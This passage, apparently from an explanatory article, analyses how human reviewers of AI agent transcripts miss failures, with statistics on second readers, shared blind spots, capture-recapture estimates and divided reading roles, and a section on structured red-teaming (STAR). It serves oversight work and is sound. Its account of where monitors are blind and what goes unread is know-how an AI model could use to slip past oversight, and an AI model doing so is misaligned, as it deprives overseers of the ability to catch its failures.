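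|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

Individual detection rates are the same in both columns, so a company can't use them to tell which situation it is in. It needs to know how often two readers miss the same failure. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, worked out a way to estimate this for one person who sees the same displays twice. Let P1 and P2 be the miss rates on the first and second viewing and P12 the share of targets missed both times. The share of targets that the person would never find is

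d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

The same formula applies to two readers, with d as the share of failures that neither would ever find. Each reader's miss rate is 0.6 in both columns. If the misses are independent, P12 is 0.36 and d is zero. With the shared blind spot, P12 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.52, and d is 0.16 / 0.32, or one half. The company can calculate P12 only for failures it knows about, which is another reason to plant some and give the same ones to two reviewers.

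When Li and colleagues had students look for a clearly visible T among Ls, the misses were almost entirely random, so a second look would catch most of them. But many reviewers can't recognize an outdated method of protecting passwords, however often they look. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. A second reader with different expertise is therefore likely to add more than one with the same background.

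More readers also produce more false alarms. If three readers each have an independent false alarm rate of 5%, at least one of them will flag 14% of acceptable transcripts. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to 0.7%, but the detection rate falls to 35%, below that of a single reader. A third reader who settles disagreements can remove some false alarms with a smaller loss in detection, but won't see failures that both of the first two miss.

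A company that leaves most of its transcripts unread may find more failures by having reviewers read new transcripts than by assigning second readers. Suppose it can afford 3,000 readings, 1% of transcripts contain a failure, and each reviewer catches 40% of the failures they read. Reading 3,000 transcripts once would find 12 of 30 failures. Reading 1,000 transcripts three times would find about 8 of 10, even if the reviewers had no shared blind spots. Second readers make more sense when missing a failure in a particular transcript would have serious consequences, or when the company wants to know how much its reviewers miss.

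### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Reviewers can estimate how many failures two independent readers both missed by comparing what each found, even without planted failures. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

Suppose one reader finds 30 failures and another finds 24, and 12 of these are the same. The second reader found 12 of the first reader's 30, or 40%. If that reader also found 40% of all the failures, there must be 24 / 0.4, or 60. In general,

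total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Together the readers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 failures, so they missed about 18 of the estimated 60. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 shared failures. A 95% interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so the readers could have missed anywhere from almost none to more than 30.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 failures, 40 of which neither reader can recognize. Of the other 60, the first reader finds 30 and the second finds 24, and both find 12 of the same ones. Their results and the estimate of 60 are the same as before, but they have missed 58 failures instead of 18.

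The estimate is also too low when some failures are harder to find than others. If 30 failures are easy (each reader catches 80%) and 70 are hard (each catches 10%), each reader finds 31 and they have about 20 in common. The formula then gives a total of 48, when there are 100. The second reader finds most of the same easy failures as the first, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

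For software inspections, *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends a model that allows for such differences, with an estimator called the jackknife. With two readers, its simplest version takes the number of distinct failures found and adds half the number that only one reader found. In the example, that gives 42 + 22/2, or 53. This is better than 48 but still barely half the true total, because any such formula relies on the failures that readers report.

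Other problems push the estimate up. If the readers look for different things, they will find fewer of the same failures, and the smaller overlap will raise the estimate of how many remain. False alarms also raise it, because two readers rarely report the same one. Someone has to check the reports and decide which ones describe the same failure before doing the calculation.

### A different job for each reader

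Software engineers have tried to keep inspectors from missing the same faults by giving them different jobs. In scenario-based reading, each inspector follows a procedure for finding one class of fault. In perspective-based reading, one inspector might read a document as its future user, another as the designer and a third as the tester. The tester might have to write test cases from the document, which would expose a requirement too vague to test.

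One reader of an agent's transcript could check every claim against the tool results. A second could list what the user permitted and compare the list with the agent's actions, and a third could check whether the agent did everything the user asked.

In the 1990s, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili found that people using scenarios detected more faults in requirements documents than people using checklists or no particular method. Attempts to repeat the result were mixed, and some found no advantage. In one set of studies on perspective-based reading, 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom inspected code, and teams using the method found more distinct defects with less effort than teams using checklists. Other experiments gave conflicting results, and researchers were still retesting the idea in *PBR vs. checklist* (2006).

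Both results could be right. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of failure, and each specialist catches 70% of one kind but only 15% of the others. Together, three independent specialists catch 1 − 0.3 × 0.85², or 78%. Three general readers who each catch 40% of all failures also catch 78% together if their misses are independent, so dividing the work gains nothing. But if half the failures are invisible to all the general readers, and each still catches 40% overall, together they catch only 50%, compared with the specialists' 78%. The benefit of dividing the work therefore depends on how often general readers miss the same failures, which may vary between experiments.

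Specialists can also do worse than general readers on failures outside every specialist's assignment. If three specialists each independently catch 15% of those failures, together they catch 39%, about the same as one general reader.

### Tests on model output

Researchers have used several of these methods on model output, but mostly to measure reviewers or collect labels, not to test whether the method helps reviewers catch more harmful behavior.

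| Method | Where researchers measured its effect on detection | Use on model output |
|---|---|---|
| Planted failures with feedback | Letter searches, simulated baggage, medical images | Planted failures used to measure misses, but without the feedback |
| Training | Peer review of medical papers | Borrowed |
| Second readers | Mammography | Partly tested, on ChatGPT answers rated "flawless" |
| Overlap between readers | Software inspection | Borrowed |
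| A different job for each reader | Software inspection | Partly tested, as structured red-teaming |

Researchers already check raters with planted items, such as the misplaced answers in Hosking and colleagues' study. A rater who catches a misplaced answer is reading, but may still miss a subtle factual error, which is much harder to notice. Anthropic's planted permission prompts were a harder test, but each tester saw only one, so the experiment couldn't show whether practice with planted commands would have helped.

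The closest test of divided reading is *STAR* (2024), a method for red-teaming language models. It generates instructions by filling in a set of parameters, whereas Ganguli and colleagues mostly let people choose their own attacks. In an invented example, one person is asked to seek medical misinformation about pregnancy and another to provoke a stereotype about older workers. The developer can direct people to areas they might not have explored on their own. *STAR* reports that this makes exploration more targeted at no extra cost.

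The method also matches annotators to the task by expertise or demographic group, which could remove a shared blind spot. When annotators disagree, an arbitration step uses their written reasoning. This resembles using a third radiologist, but the written reasoning may also show whether one annotator overlooked something or the two have different values.

*STAR* tests a way of finding and labeling failures, but doesn't measure what share of a known set of failures annotators detect. If matched annotators report more harm, they may be better at recognizing it or more willing to report it. A developer could distinguish these explanations by giving matched and unmatched annotators the same mix of planted failures and acceptable answers, then comparing their detection and false alarm rates.
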